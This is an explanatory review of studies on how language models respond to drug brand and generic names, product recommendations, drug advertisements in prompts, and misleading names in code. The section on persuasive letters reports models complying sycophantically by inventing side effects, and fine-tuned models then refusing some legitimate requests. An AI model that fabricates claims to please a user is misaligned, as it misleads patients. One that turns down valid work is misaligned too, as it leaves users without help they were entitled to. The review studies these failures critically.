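Mo and colleagues altered drug names piece by piece, so most of the resulting names don't refer to any real drug. Other researchers have replaced the whole name with another real name for the same drug. For example, acetaminophen is the active ingredient of Tylenol, so a question about what the drug does should get the same answer whichever name it uses.

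Replacing a generic name with a brand name also removes a clue to what the drug does. The ending *-prazole* in omeprazole signals a group of drugs that reduce stomach acid, while the brand name Prilosec lacks it. A model that relied on the ending would need to have learned separately what Prilosec is.

### Brand names in exam questions

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 23 models on medical exam questions with brand and generic drug names swapped. They started from RxNorm, a US drug vocabulary that links 2,271 generic names to 6,961 brand names. They dropped brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today", and a doctor chose one brand for each remaining generic name, which left 525 pairs. A program then swapped the names in the questions and answer options of two collections, MedQA and MedMCQA.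 Two doctors removed questions that no longer made sense, for instance because the brand was a skin product and the patient received the drug intravenously. This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

Exam writers nearly always use generic names. The program replaced a generic name with a brand name 1,442 times but found only 29 brand names to replace, so Gallifant and colleagues report results only for the change from generic to brand. The table shows the share of right answers for six of the models.

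| Model | MedQA, original | MedQA, brand names | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 88.4% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 75.4% | 74.1% | 77.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% | 72.8% | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.9% | 55.0% | 59.2% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5% | 53.4% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models, by about 4 percentage points on average across all 23. GPT-4o got 656 of the 726 questions right in their original form and 635 with brand names. More than 21 of its answers may have changed, since some could have gone from wrong to right.

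A few of the results for commercial models look odd. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 97%, well above the newer and stronger GPT-4o, and Gemini 1 Pro did better with brand names. The open models are more consistent, and scores dropped for every one with 7 billion parameters or more. Gallifant and colleagues conclude that the drop grows with a model's size, but the smallest models scored close to guessing, so their scores could not fall much. The better models show no clear trend. The larger Qwen2 model's score fell less than the smaller one's (3.8 points against 6.8), while the larger Llama 3 model's fell slightly more (6.9 against 6.1).

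When Gallifant and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about which brand name goes with which generic name, the larger models got over 97% right. So not knowing the pairs can't explain most of the drop in those models. But matching the names when asked is easier than making the connection unprompted while answering a question about a patient.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drop says little about the models people use in late 2026.

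### Memorised questions and other explanations

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the exam questions. A model that had memorised a question and its answer would do well on the original wording but might do worse when the drug's name was changed. To see how likely memorisation was, they searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for eight-word runs from the questions. They reported an overlap of 99% for the MedQA test questions and 34% for the MedMCQA questions.

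If the models had relied on memorised wording, one would expect accuracy to fall more on MedQA, but it fell by an average of 2.4 points there and 5.4 points on MedMCQA. Gallifant and colleagues still think the difference in overlap is the likely reason MedMCQA had the bigger drop. They could be right if models can still recognise a thoroughly memorised question when a word or two changes. However, MedQA questions also tend to describe a patient at length, which leaves more clues when the drug's name changes.

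Overlap between test questions and training data is weak evidence that a model has memorised the answers. OLMo-1.7-7B was trained only on Dolma, which contains text matching nearly all of the MedQA questions, yet it answered 31% of them correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%.

Models with extra medical training provide better evidence. Llama-3-8B scored 60% with the original names and 53% with brand names, while its best medically trained version scored 85% and 70%. The training therefore added 25 points on the original questions but only 17 on the brand-name versions, so about a third of the improvement depended on the wording. Either memorised test questions or practice on exam-style text, which seldom uses brand names, would explain this.

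Memorisation is also a concern with later models. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* looked for signs that models had public medical test questions in their training text. It found the most in MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and both models did notably worse on 200 questions without such signs. This suggests that memorised questions can raise scores, but the study didn't change any drug names, so it doesn't show that memorisation causes the drop with brand names.

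A simpler explanation is that training data contains much less text that refers to drugs by their brand names. In Dolma, the median generic name occurs about 137,000 times and the median brand name about 700 times. A model may have learned a great deal about omeprazole but little about Prilosec beyond the fact that it is omeprazole. The brand name also lacks the ending "-prazole", which indicates the drug's class, and this could make questions harder to answer, particularly those about class.

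Researchers could separate these explanations with some further tests:

- **New questions:** Unpublished questions, each in a generic and a brand version, would rule out memorised wording.
- **Names in the prompt:** Adding a line such as "Prilosec is omeprazole" would show whether the models had failed to connect the names.
- **Endings:** If endings matter, accuracy should fall more for drugs whose generic names have an informative ending than for other drugs.

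The answers depend on which name is used, probably because the brand name "Prilosec" helped the models less than the generic name did. Nothing suggests that the models inferred a false meaning from "Prilosec", as they may have done with "New Snow".

### Cancer drugs

Several of the same researchers later tested models on cancer drug names. In *Reliability of large language model knowledge across brand and generic cancer drug names*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o four kinds of task. The first was to match names, with 367 questions from generic to brand and 2,516 from brand to generic. The models answered 84% to 97% correctly. GPT-4o scored 97.4% at finding the generic name and 94.7% at finding the brand name.

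A word-association task gave the models a drug's brand and generic names together and had them assign each name words such as "effective" or "ineffective". GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured the brand names. Its odds of choosing "effective" were 1.43 times as high for the brand as for the generic name, and its odds of choosing "side effect free" were 1.76 times as high. If the model called half the generic names effective, for example, odds 1.43 times as high would mean it called 59% of the brand names effective. The two GPT-4 models showed no significant difference for most of the words.

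The researchers also asked the models for information about each drug separately and had another program rate the tone of each answer from 0 (negative) to 2 (positive). This time, generic names scored higher than brand names, averaging 0.95 versus 0.67 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.00 versus 0.93 for GPT-4o. Because the two tests gave opposite results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, it is hard to say that the model prefers brands in general rather than only in one artificial task. The names themselves may also have affected the ratings, if the researchers left them in the text.

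The two more clinical tasks showed little difference between brand and generic names, but neither was a good test of whether names matter. On 1,000 four-option questions about drug interactions, no model got more than 26% right with either kind of name. Guessing would get about 25%, so changing the names could hardly lower the scores.

The last task used 2,438 questions about patients on immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a cancer. The models rated how likely it was that a new symptom was a side effect of the treatment, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely). GPT-4o's average ratings ranged from 3.06 to 3.13 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 3.82 to 3.92, whichever names the questions used. The symptoms all came from a list of known immunotherapy side effects, so a model that tends to attribute symptoms to the treatment would give high ratings under any name. The description of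 the patient's cancer may also have let the models infer the treatment without relying on its name.

Gallifant and colleagues found models that could match a cancer drug's brand and generic names but still described the drug differently under each name. They did not find that the name changed medical judgements much.

### Letters that treat one drug as two

A model's ability to match a drug's brand and generic names is most useful when the user doesn't know that both mean the same drug. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. A good answer would point out that they are the same drug.

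The researchers asked five models to write a persuasive letter about each of 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare. Each letter was to say that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. Requests with the names swapped gave similar results.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each wrote all 50 requested letters, while Llama3-8B wrote 47 and Llama3-70B wrote 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the replies by whether the model complied and whether it explained the mistake. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 98% of a sample of 50.

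Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt. In one version, they told the models that they could refuse and encouraged them to look for a flaw in the request. In another, they told the models to recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering. A third version combined the two.

| Model | Refusals, plain request (of 50) | Refusals, permission to refuse | Refusals, permission and recall hint |
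|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 32 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 31 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | – | 31 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 | Little change | 46 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | Little change | At least 33 |

With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the right reason in all 47 of their refusals. In 33 of its 50 replies, Llama3-8B refused without explaining that the two drugs were the same. The recall hint on its own helped GPT-4 and Llama3-8B most.

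### Reliance on names, or eagerness to please

Chen and colleagues interpret the letters as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. The letters at first look more like a clear case of override, in which the models followed the names although they knew that the contents were the same. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the effect of the prompts supports the sycophancy interpretation. Permission to refuse contains no information about drugs, yet it raised GPT-4's refusals from 0 to 32, so the model must already have been able to find something wrong with the request. Omar and colleagues similarly found that a one-line warning made models question invented medical terms.

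Permission alone might have made the models refuse more requests of every kind. Testing that would require using the same prompts with two drugs that really differ. But general caution can't explain why GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the correct reason 47 times when they also had the recall hint.

The case is weaker for the smaller models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which may have written some of their letters because they did not know that the two names referred to the same drug. Chen and colleagues did not retest whether the models could match these 50 pairs but relied on the exam study. That study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and both Llama models, but not GPT-4o-mini, and the small models did worse at matching names than the large ones.

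The exact wording of the recall hint is also unclear. Chen and colleagues describe it as an instruction to recall the relationship between the names, but they also write that they told the models the names referred to the same drug. The difference matters for interpreting GPT-4o-mini's results, because it still failed to refuse 19 requests with both additions. If the prompt stated that the drugs were the same, the model did not act on that information; otherwise, it may have failed to recall it.

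The request is also not always as illogical as Chen and colleagues suggest. A brand-name product and its generic version share an active ingredient but can differ in their other ingredients, and a fault in one company's tablets would be a good reason to switch. The letters are false because the models invented side effects and presented them as news.

As a control to measure how much the names contribute, a tester could ask for a letter telling people to stop taking acetaminophen because of new side effects and to take acetaminophen instead. A model that also wrote this letter would be complying with almost anything. If the model refused this request but wrote the letter about Tylenol and acetaminophen, it would have missed the contradiction because the drug had two names.

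Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of refusals with good explanations, written by larger models. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, with the right reason in 79. Llama3-8B's rose from 30 to 99, with the right reason in 70. Refusals also rose for requests about singers, places, and writers and their pen names, so the models learned more than a list of drug pairs.

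The training also made the models refuse some reasonable requests. Of 20 such requests, including letters about real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance, since the models explained their refusals and did about as well as before on general tests. But a model that turns down a quarter or more of valid requests has partly learned to reject this kind of letter, whatever names it contains.

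### Synonyms and drug interactions

A more recent experiment asks for a plain yes or no, which removes the pressure to please the user. In *ColdDDI*, a test of whether models can predict drug interactions, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, to say whether two drugs interact. They tested it on drugs whose interactions were not in the training data, then replaced both drugs' usual names with synonyms from DrugBank, a drug database, and asked again. The synonyms were other names for the same substance, as paracetamol is for acetaminophen, and the researchers left out those that differed only slightly in spelling.

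One version of the model received only the drug names, while the other also received facts about each drug, such as the enzymes that process it and the proteins it acts on. These facts stayed the same when the names changed. The table gives the results for both versions on 556 pairs of drugs. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of "Yes" to a pair with a recorded interaction than to a pair without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

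| Measure | Names only | Names and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer under both sets of names | 73% | 85% |
| Average change in the probability of "Yes" | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Correlation between the two probabilities | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| AUC with the usual names | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| AUC with synonyms | 0.64 | 0.75 |

When given only the names, the model changed its answer for 27% of the pairs. Its predictions therefore depended heavily on the spelling, though this could be because such a small model had never learned what many of the synonyms mean. It was much more consistent when it also had the facts, and Liang and colleagues conclude that its performance does not come from memorising the names as strings of letters. That conclusion is reasonable, but the model may still not have recognised each drug under both names, since it could have relied mostly on the facts.

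A related test suggests that it often did. When the researchers replaced the drug names with "DRUG_A" and "DRUG_B" but kept the facts, the AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Keeping the names but replacing the enzymes and proteins with "ENTITY" lowered it to 0.74. The names mattered more when the database listed no enzyme or other protein that could link the two drugs. For interactions that change how much of a drug is in the body, hiding the names lowered the AUC from 0.60 to 0.56 for these pairs but raised it slightly, from 0.88 to 0.89, for pairs with a recorded link. The model thus seems to have used the names mainly when the facts didn't settle the question, more to fill gaps in the facts than to override them.

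Memorisation is a rival explanation here too, since Llama's training data may have included the interactions before Liang and colleagues trained it further. They reasoned that memorisation would make the model do best on older drugs, which have had more time to appear in books and articles. Instead, it found 69% of the interactions when the older drug in the pair was approved before 2000, and 97% when both drugs came out in 2020 or later. The 97% is based on only about 20 interactions, and the model's AUC did not rise steadily with the year. Liang and colleagues suggest that DrugBank has fuller records for newer drugs, which would give the model more facts to use.

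## Which product models recommend when several contain the same drug

A doctor who has decided on sertraline for a patient with depression still has to choose a product. Zoloft is the original brand, and many other companies sell cheaper tablets, usually under the generic name. In *Large Language Models Show Product Name Convergence in Drug Recommendations* (*Nature Health*, October 2026), Sato and colleagues studied which products language models recommend once the active ingredient has been chosen.

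### A name's meaning and a name's fame

Most of the names discussed so far could influence a model through their meaning. "Saiga Horn" refers to an ingredient, the *-cillin* in the unfamiliar name "Dimicillin" indicates a drug class, and "heart and brain health" describes a purpose. "Zoloft" doesn't describe the drug in any of these ways, but it can still influence a model through its fame, meaning how often and how prominently it appears in the model's training text.

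A model that always recommends the most famous product may correctly identify what every product contains and still give poor advice, because the patient could get the same drug for less. This mistake also differs from being misled by a name's meaning, which makes the model wrong about what the product contains or does.

### One product in 97.5% of first choices

Wanjek (2026) explains in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that Sato and colleagues created more than 177,000 fictional patients. They covered 123 disease-drug pairs, with about 1,440 patients per pair. Each description gave the disease, the active ingredient and details such as the patient's demographic and economic circumstances.

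The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4, and two from Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash and the medical model MedGemma. According to Pace's *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* (2026), each model had to name three products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A press release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), puts the total at about 880,000 answers, one per model for each patient.

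On average, a single product made up 97.5% of first choices, or all but about 36 in a pair with 1,440 patients. The FDA had approved an average of 5.5 products for each ingredient, so if the models had picked at random, each product would have come first about 18% of the time.

These favourites were mostly brand-name drugs, products that rank high in Google searches and products with their own Wikipedia page. According to Pace, the models tended to pass over recently approved products and the ones doctors prescribe most, and sometimes recommended products no longer on sale. The recommendations matched real prescriptions in only 29.7% of answers, according to 24 Канал's *Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов*, a Ukrainian news report.

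The 97.5% figure is less alarming than it looks, because the bias lies in which product the models favoured rather than in how consistently they chose it. A patient's age or sex seldom gives a reason to prefer one company's tablets over another's, so a pharmacist asked the same question 1,440 times might also give the same answer each time. A model that always recommended the cheapest generic would score 100%.

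What a patient can afford, however, is a good reason to recommend a different product. Yet the models' first choice was nearly always the same for poor patients as for rich ones.

In some cases, one product may be the right answer. For instance, semaglutide is sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss, so naming the disease narrows the choice. This can't explain the whole result, because JST states that each pair of disease and drug had several products.

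### What following the advice would cost

Sato and colleagues also simulated replacing the products that doctors actually prescribe with the models' choices. Pharmacies would spend $55.6 million more a year on the drugs, an increase that Wanjek describes as roughly eleven times the original total. That implies an original total of about $5 million.

Pace gives the same dollar amount but calls it a rise of "over 1%", which would imply an original total of around $5 billion. The most likely explanation is confusion over a comma. Eleven times is 1,100%, but in Italian, which uses a comma as the decimal mark, "1,100%" means 1.1%. JST says that costs could rise markedly, which also fits Wanjek's version.

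A rise of this size is plausible for drugs with cheap generics, but it wouldn't apply to all medicines, since many are sold as only one product. It would also require patients to receive the exact product the model recommends. Pharmacists in the United States can often supply a generic when a doctor has prescribed the brand, so the real increase would probably be smaller. 24 Канал reports that the models chose costlier options in 74.5% of cases, but its wording doesn't make clear whether these were the most expensive products on the market or just more expensive than the ones doctors prescribe.

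When the researchers told the models to prioritize cheaper or generic products, the recommendations shifted somewhat toward them but stayed concentrated on a few products. The shift shows that the models had learned something about cheaper alternatives but did not use it unless told to.

The shift may have been only partial because the models disregarded the instruction for some drugs, or because they had not learned what the products cost. Adding a price list to the prompt would separate these explanations. Continuing to favor one product isn't a problem in itself, because a model that switched every patient from Zoloft to the same cheap generic would have followed the instruction fully.

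### Does fame cause the choice?

Brand-name products tend to rank high on Google and have Wikipedia pages because the company that develops a drug usually sells it without competition for years, until its patents run out. Trials, news reports and official documents from those years often use the brand name. A model trained on such text might favour the brand because the name appears so often, because the text links the name to evidence that the drug works, or because the text presents the brand as the standard version. A correlation between visibility and recommendations is consistent with all three explanations.

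If the models were reproducing medical practice, they should favour the products that doctors prescribe most, and they tended not to. They also recommended products that are no longer sold, which can't be the best choice for a patient, so those recommendations probably come from old text. Their neglect of new products also suggests that the models rely on their training text, since less has been written about these products and some may have appeared after the model's training. The training text is therefore a likely source of the preference, but these results don't show that fame is the feature of the text that matters.

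Simple word frequency is not enough to explain it. Generic names were far more common than brand names in the training text that Gallifant and colleagues searched, so a model that wrote the more common name would answer "sertraline". But most mentions of a generic name refer to the drug in general, not to one company's tablets. Among names that refer to a single product, Zoloft may well be the most common.

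The models also don't seem to contain more information about a drug under its brand name, since Gallifant and colleagues found that accuracy on exam questions usually fell when brand names replaced generic ones.

Researchers could compare how often models recommend different brands of the same drug. The asthma drug albuterol, for example, has been sold as Ventolin, Proventil and ProAir. If models consistently picked the most visible brand, a preference for brands over generics could not fully explain the choice. However, that brand might also be the oldest or have the most research behind it.

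A more convincing experiment would be to list a drug's products in the prompt with their prices, forms and approval dates, then swap the names and leave everything else in place. If the model kept recommending whichever product was called "Zoloft", the name would be the cause. But the model might favor that name because it is famous or because of what the model has learned about Zoloft. To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of a small model on text about two invented brands with identical descriptions, mentioning one brand ten times and the other ten thousand times, and swap which brand is mentioned more in half of the copies.

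### An advertisement in the prompt

There is experimental evidence that promotional text in a prompt can change which drug a model chooses. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a test of 12 models with 33 cases written by doctors. When the prompt included a clearly labelled drug advertisement, the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% to 47.6%. The test did not cover promotional text in training data.

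*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French blog post about the same test, reports that the models had to choose among four drugs for each patient. The advertisement came just before the case and described the product without asking the model to recommend it. The effect was more than 20 percentage points for each of the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. Three Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no clear effect. The advertisements changed which acceptable treatment the models chose but did not make them recommend unsuitable treatments or an unproven food supplement.

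The comparison was controlled, so the advertisement must have caused the change. But an advertisement contains arguments as well as a name, and the models may have responded to the arguments rather than the name. When the models explained their choice, answers that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. An advertisement making the same claims for "Product A" would help to show how much the name added. The four options were also different drugs, whereas the products in Sato and colleagues' study shared an active ingredient.

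Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in both studies. The five models in Sato and colleagues' study picked a single product in an average of 97.5% of cases, so Claude must have done so in at least 87.5%, even if the other four always did. A model can therefore be hard to sway with an advertisement and still strongly favour one product, and that preference may even be part of why the advertisement has less effect.

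### Choosing a product or naming a drug

People often say "Tylenol" when they mean any acetaminophen. A model that writes "Zoloft" may likewise be using a familiar name for sertraline rather than recommending a particular company's tablets.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 mental health cases. They wrote each case three ways: as a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They searched the 35,055 answers for three drugs and the best-known brand of each. The table shows how often answers that mentioned a drug included that brand name, with or without the generic name.

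| Drug and brand | Clinician asking | Caregiver asking | Patient asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |

Who describes the case may affect which name is best to use, though it doesn't affect which product is best for the patient. Many patients know the name Zoloft better than sertraline, and a doctor would also adjust the wording for them. The rise from 17% to 35% therefore looks more like a change in wording than in the product recommended.

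Flathers and colleagues say they cannot distinguish such a change from the effects of marketing. The versions also differed in more than who was asking, since the clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one and the patient's version named it in only seven. The search also counted every mention of a brand, including any that advised against the drug.

Vyvanse stands out because most answers used the brand name even when the reader was a clinician. Generic versions reached the US market only in 2023, so Vyvanse was the only product for much of the period covered by the models' training text. "Lisdexamfetamine" is also a long word. Three drugs are too few to show which reason matters more.

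Flathers and colleagues write that a model that uses brand names, whatever the cause, becomes "an unwitting sales representative for a particular manufacturer". This criticism is most convincing when the brand name appears alone, as Vyvanse did in a third of the mentions to patients and caregivers, because the reader may not find out that a generic exists. An answer that says "sertraline (Zoloft)" gives the reader both names to take to a pharmacist.

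When patients asked for advice, about two-thirds of the answers that mentioned sertraline did not mention Zoloft at all, which is very different from Sato and colleagues' results. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Sato and colleagues had already given the active ingredient and wanted the names of products, so answering "sertraline" would sound like repeating the question. The models' preference for brands may thus be partly a preference for names that identify a single product. A tester could check this by asking a model that has just recommended Zoloft whether generic sertraline would do as well. A yes would probably mean that the model was naming the drug, while an invented reason to insist on Zoloft would mean that it had chosen the product.

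This ambiguity doesn't arise with mental health apps because they have no generic names, so a model that recommends Headspace has selected a product. When Flathers and colleagues asked about apps, the models recommended Headspace and Calm, two widely downloaded apps, for all 19 cases. The question again made a large difference. For a case of ordinary stress that needed no treatment, the models recommended Headspace in 84% of answers when asked whether there were any apps they would recommend, but in only 6.5% when asked what they would recommend in general. In a separate test, models rated options for the same case from −3 to +3. They gave Headspace an average of 2.2 and using no app more than 2.6.

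## Classification when the contents are in the prompt

Override is when a model follows a name even though it knows the contents. A test for override has to state the contents in the prompt and change only the name. Li and colleagues' retrieval experiment put the official recipes in the prompt but did not vary the names.

### Assigning medicines to classes

Classification seems well suited to this test, because a product's class depends on what it contains or does, but its name often suggests a class too. The standard system for medicines is the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification. Its second level has codes such as N02 for painkillers and B01 for drugs that prevent blood clots.

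In *AI-Powered Drug Classification and Indication Mapping for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (2025), Ogorek, Rhoads and colleagues had GPT-4o assign second-level ATC codes to prescriptions from Canada and the United States. Each entry gave the drug's name, as it appeared in a pill-dispenser company's database, and the daily dose, but no ingredients. In a random sample of 200 entries, they rated 175 answers as perfect, 10 as having a minor problem and 15 a major one. For comparison, a program searched Google for each name plus "ATC code" and picked the most frequent code in the results. It gave an acceptable answer for 165 entries, but the grading was simpler because it had to find only one code, while GPT-4o had to find up to two.

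These figures show how well GPT-4o can classify a drug from its name, which is often enough. An entry such as "apo-ramipril" is a manufacturer's prefix followed by the generic name, so it includes the active ingredient's name. To classify a brand name such as Synthroid, the model must have learned what the product contains. Ogorek and colleagues did not separate the effect of the name from that of the contents, and they could not have done so with these entries, because removing the name would have left only a dose.

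One error does look name-driven. GPT-4o reasoned about Statex, a Canadian brand of morphine, as if it were a statin, a type of cholesterol drug. Ogorek and colleagues suspect that the similar spelling caused the mistake but could not reproduce it. The prompt did not mention morphine, so this would be gap-filling rather than override. GPT-4o did not recognise Mya, a contraceptive whose name offers no such clue.

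Varying the dose of aspirin was a small test of whether the model used information other than the name. Aspirin prevents clots at low doses and relieves pain at higher ones. When asked for the codes alone, GPT-4o ranked clot prevention first at every dose from 81 mg to 3,900 mg a day, even when told to prioritise the dose. When prompted to reason before answering, it chose clot prevention for 81 mg and pain relief for 650 mg. The model could evidently relate aspirin's dose to its use, and the dose was in the prompt, but the short answers depended only on the word "aspirin". This resembles override, except that "aspirin" is an accurate name, and the model may have given the drug's most common long-term use.

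*A Weighted Voting Approach for Traditional Chinese Medicine Formula Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 2,441 Chinese formulas, each listed with its name, ingredients, effects and uses. The task was to assign each formula to one of 21 classes, such as formulas that clear heat or calm the mind. The researchers fine-tuned ten language models on 1,999 of the formulas and tested them on the other 442. The best single model, Qwen-14B, classified 75.3% correctly, and a weighted vote of three Qwen models reached 77.2%. A model that always chose the largest class would be right about 17% of the time.

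Wang, Li and colleagues did not repeat the test without the names or with the names alone, so the results don't show how much the names contributed. The descriptions of the effects may have mattered more than the names or the ingredients, because the classes are groups of effects.

One error shows how hard it is to tell whether the models relied on the name. Yiwei decoction contains four herbs and rock sugar, and its official class is formulas against dryness. All ten models put it among formulas that "supplement and boost". The name means roughly "boost the stomach", and its first character, *yi*, also appears in the Chinese name of the class the models chose, so they may have matched the two names. But the decoction also treats a deficiency of the stomach's fluids, which by itself suggests a formula that supplements something, and the experts who reviewed the answer found it reasonable.

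Foods and imported goods offer examples with clearer answers. Coconut milk contains no dairy milk, and customs codes class white chocolate as sugar confectionery rather than chocolate. One could ask a model whether a product suits someone with a milk allergy, first giving only the name and then the name and the ingredients. Comparing the answers would show how much the ingredient list helps. To show that the name still misleads a model that has the list, one would also need a third version with the same ingredients under a neutral name.

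### A function with the wrong name

Computer code allows a cleaner test than ingredient lists. An ingredient list may contain an error, so a model could have a reason to trust a familiar product name over it. In code, the programmer chooses the names of functions and variables, and replacing a name everywhere it occurs doesn't change what the program does.

Here is a short function in Python. Its name suggests that it finds the largest number in a list, but it adds the numbers up.

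```python
def compute_max(values):
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result = result + v
    return result
```

The function compute_max returns 10 for the numbers 2, 3 and 5. A model that answers 5 has probably followed the name. To check, a tester should ask about the same code with the function renamed "func0". If the model answers 10 for func0 and 5 for compute_max, it followed the name instead of the code. If it gets both wrong, it may just be bad at following code.

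A question about what the function returns has only one right answer. But the name is legitimate evidence of what the function is for, because the programmer may have meant to find the largest number and made a mistake.

### Removing names and replacing them

*How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of names in code. The researchers tested GraphCodeBERT, a small model for code, on finding the program that matches a description among 999 others. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right program, so it is 100% if the right program always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. For Java programs, the score was 70.4% with the original names, 17.4% when random strings replaced all the names, and 17.0% when the researchers shuffled the names, so that a sorting function might get the name of an encryption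 function.

Shuffled names and random strings lowered the score almost equally, although only shuffled names can mislead. The drop therefore seems to come from losing useful names, and hardly any of it from following false ones. This result was likely because Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on the renamed programs, so it could learn to ignore the names. Names also mattered much less when the model judged whether two programs did the same thing. Its F1 fell from 95% to 87% with random strings and 85% with shuffled names.

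Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested four much larger models without retraining them: GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They first asked for summaries of programs from ClassEval, a collection of fairly realistic Python code, and had GPT-4o score them. Removing the meaningful names lowered the scores for whole programs from 87 to 59 for GPT-4o and from 88 to 77 for DeepSeek V3, with the other two models in between. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but without them it described line by line how the code updates a grid. This is again a loss of information, because the description omits the program's purpose but isn't false.

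Le and colleagues then had the models predict a program's output, a task where each answer is either right or wrong. They used 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition puzzles, and tried four ways of renaming. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

| Names in the code | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 90% |
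| Neutral placeholders, such as "var1" | 81% | 83% |
| Strings that look almost alike | 76% | 76% |
| Terms from unrelated fields, such as medicine | 83% | 81% |
| Names that imply the wrong behaviour | 81% | 87% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the models rely on names even for a task that shouldn't need them. The fall in accuracy supports this, but it doesn't show that the names override the contents. If the models had followed the false meanings, misleading names should have lowered accuracy more than neutral ones. They lowered it about as much on ClassEval and less on LiveCodeBench. The look-alike strings lowered it the most, probably because they make it hard to keep track of which variable is which.

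A follow-up experiment by Le and colleagues suggests that accurate, familiar names can also prompt a model to give a remembered answer that is wrong for the code and input in front of it. They gave the programs new inputs that changed the correct outputs. With the original names, GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 of the LiveCodeBench programs, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. The number fell to 5 with look-alike strings and to 2 with misleading names. Some old answers survived the renaming, so the names were not the only trigger.

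### Names borrowed from another program

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found much stronger evidence of override. They took 600 pieces of code and replaced the names with either placeholders or names from an unrelated piece. They then gave the model the altered code with two descriptions, one of the code itself and one of the code that supplied the names, and asked it to choose between them.

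| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

When placeholders replaced the original names, three of the four models chose the right description of the code almost every time. With borrowed names, the same three models chose the wrong description in 21% to 27% of cases. Neither missing information nor an inability to read the code can explain most of these errors. The cause is less clear for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also made many mistakes with placeholders.

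The size of the effect depends on the study's design. The wrong description exactly matched the borrowed names, and a user would rarely offer a model a wrong option that fits the names so closely. When the models wrote their own summaries, the wording shifted towards the program that had supplied the names but stayed closer to the program being summarized. Shen and colleagues also left the names of outside functions unchanged, because the code doesn't show what those functions do, so the version with placeholders still contained some helpful names.

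In another test, the models had to finish a function after seeing its first few lines. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 produced working code for 86% of the functions with the original names, 89% with placeholders and 57% with borrowed names. One function computes how far numbers lie from their average. When Shen and colleagues renamed it "even_odd_count", GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote lines to count even and odd numbers instead of using the average the code had already computed. This is weaker evidence that names override contents than the choice between descriptions, because an unfinished function doesn't fully determine what should come next, and a programmer would also use the name to work out its purpose.

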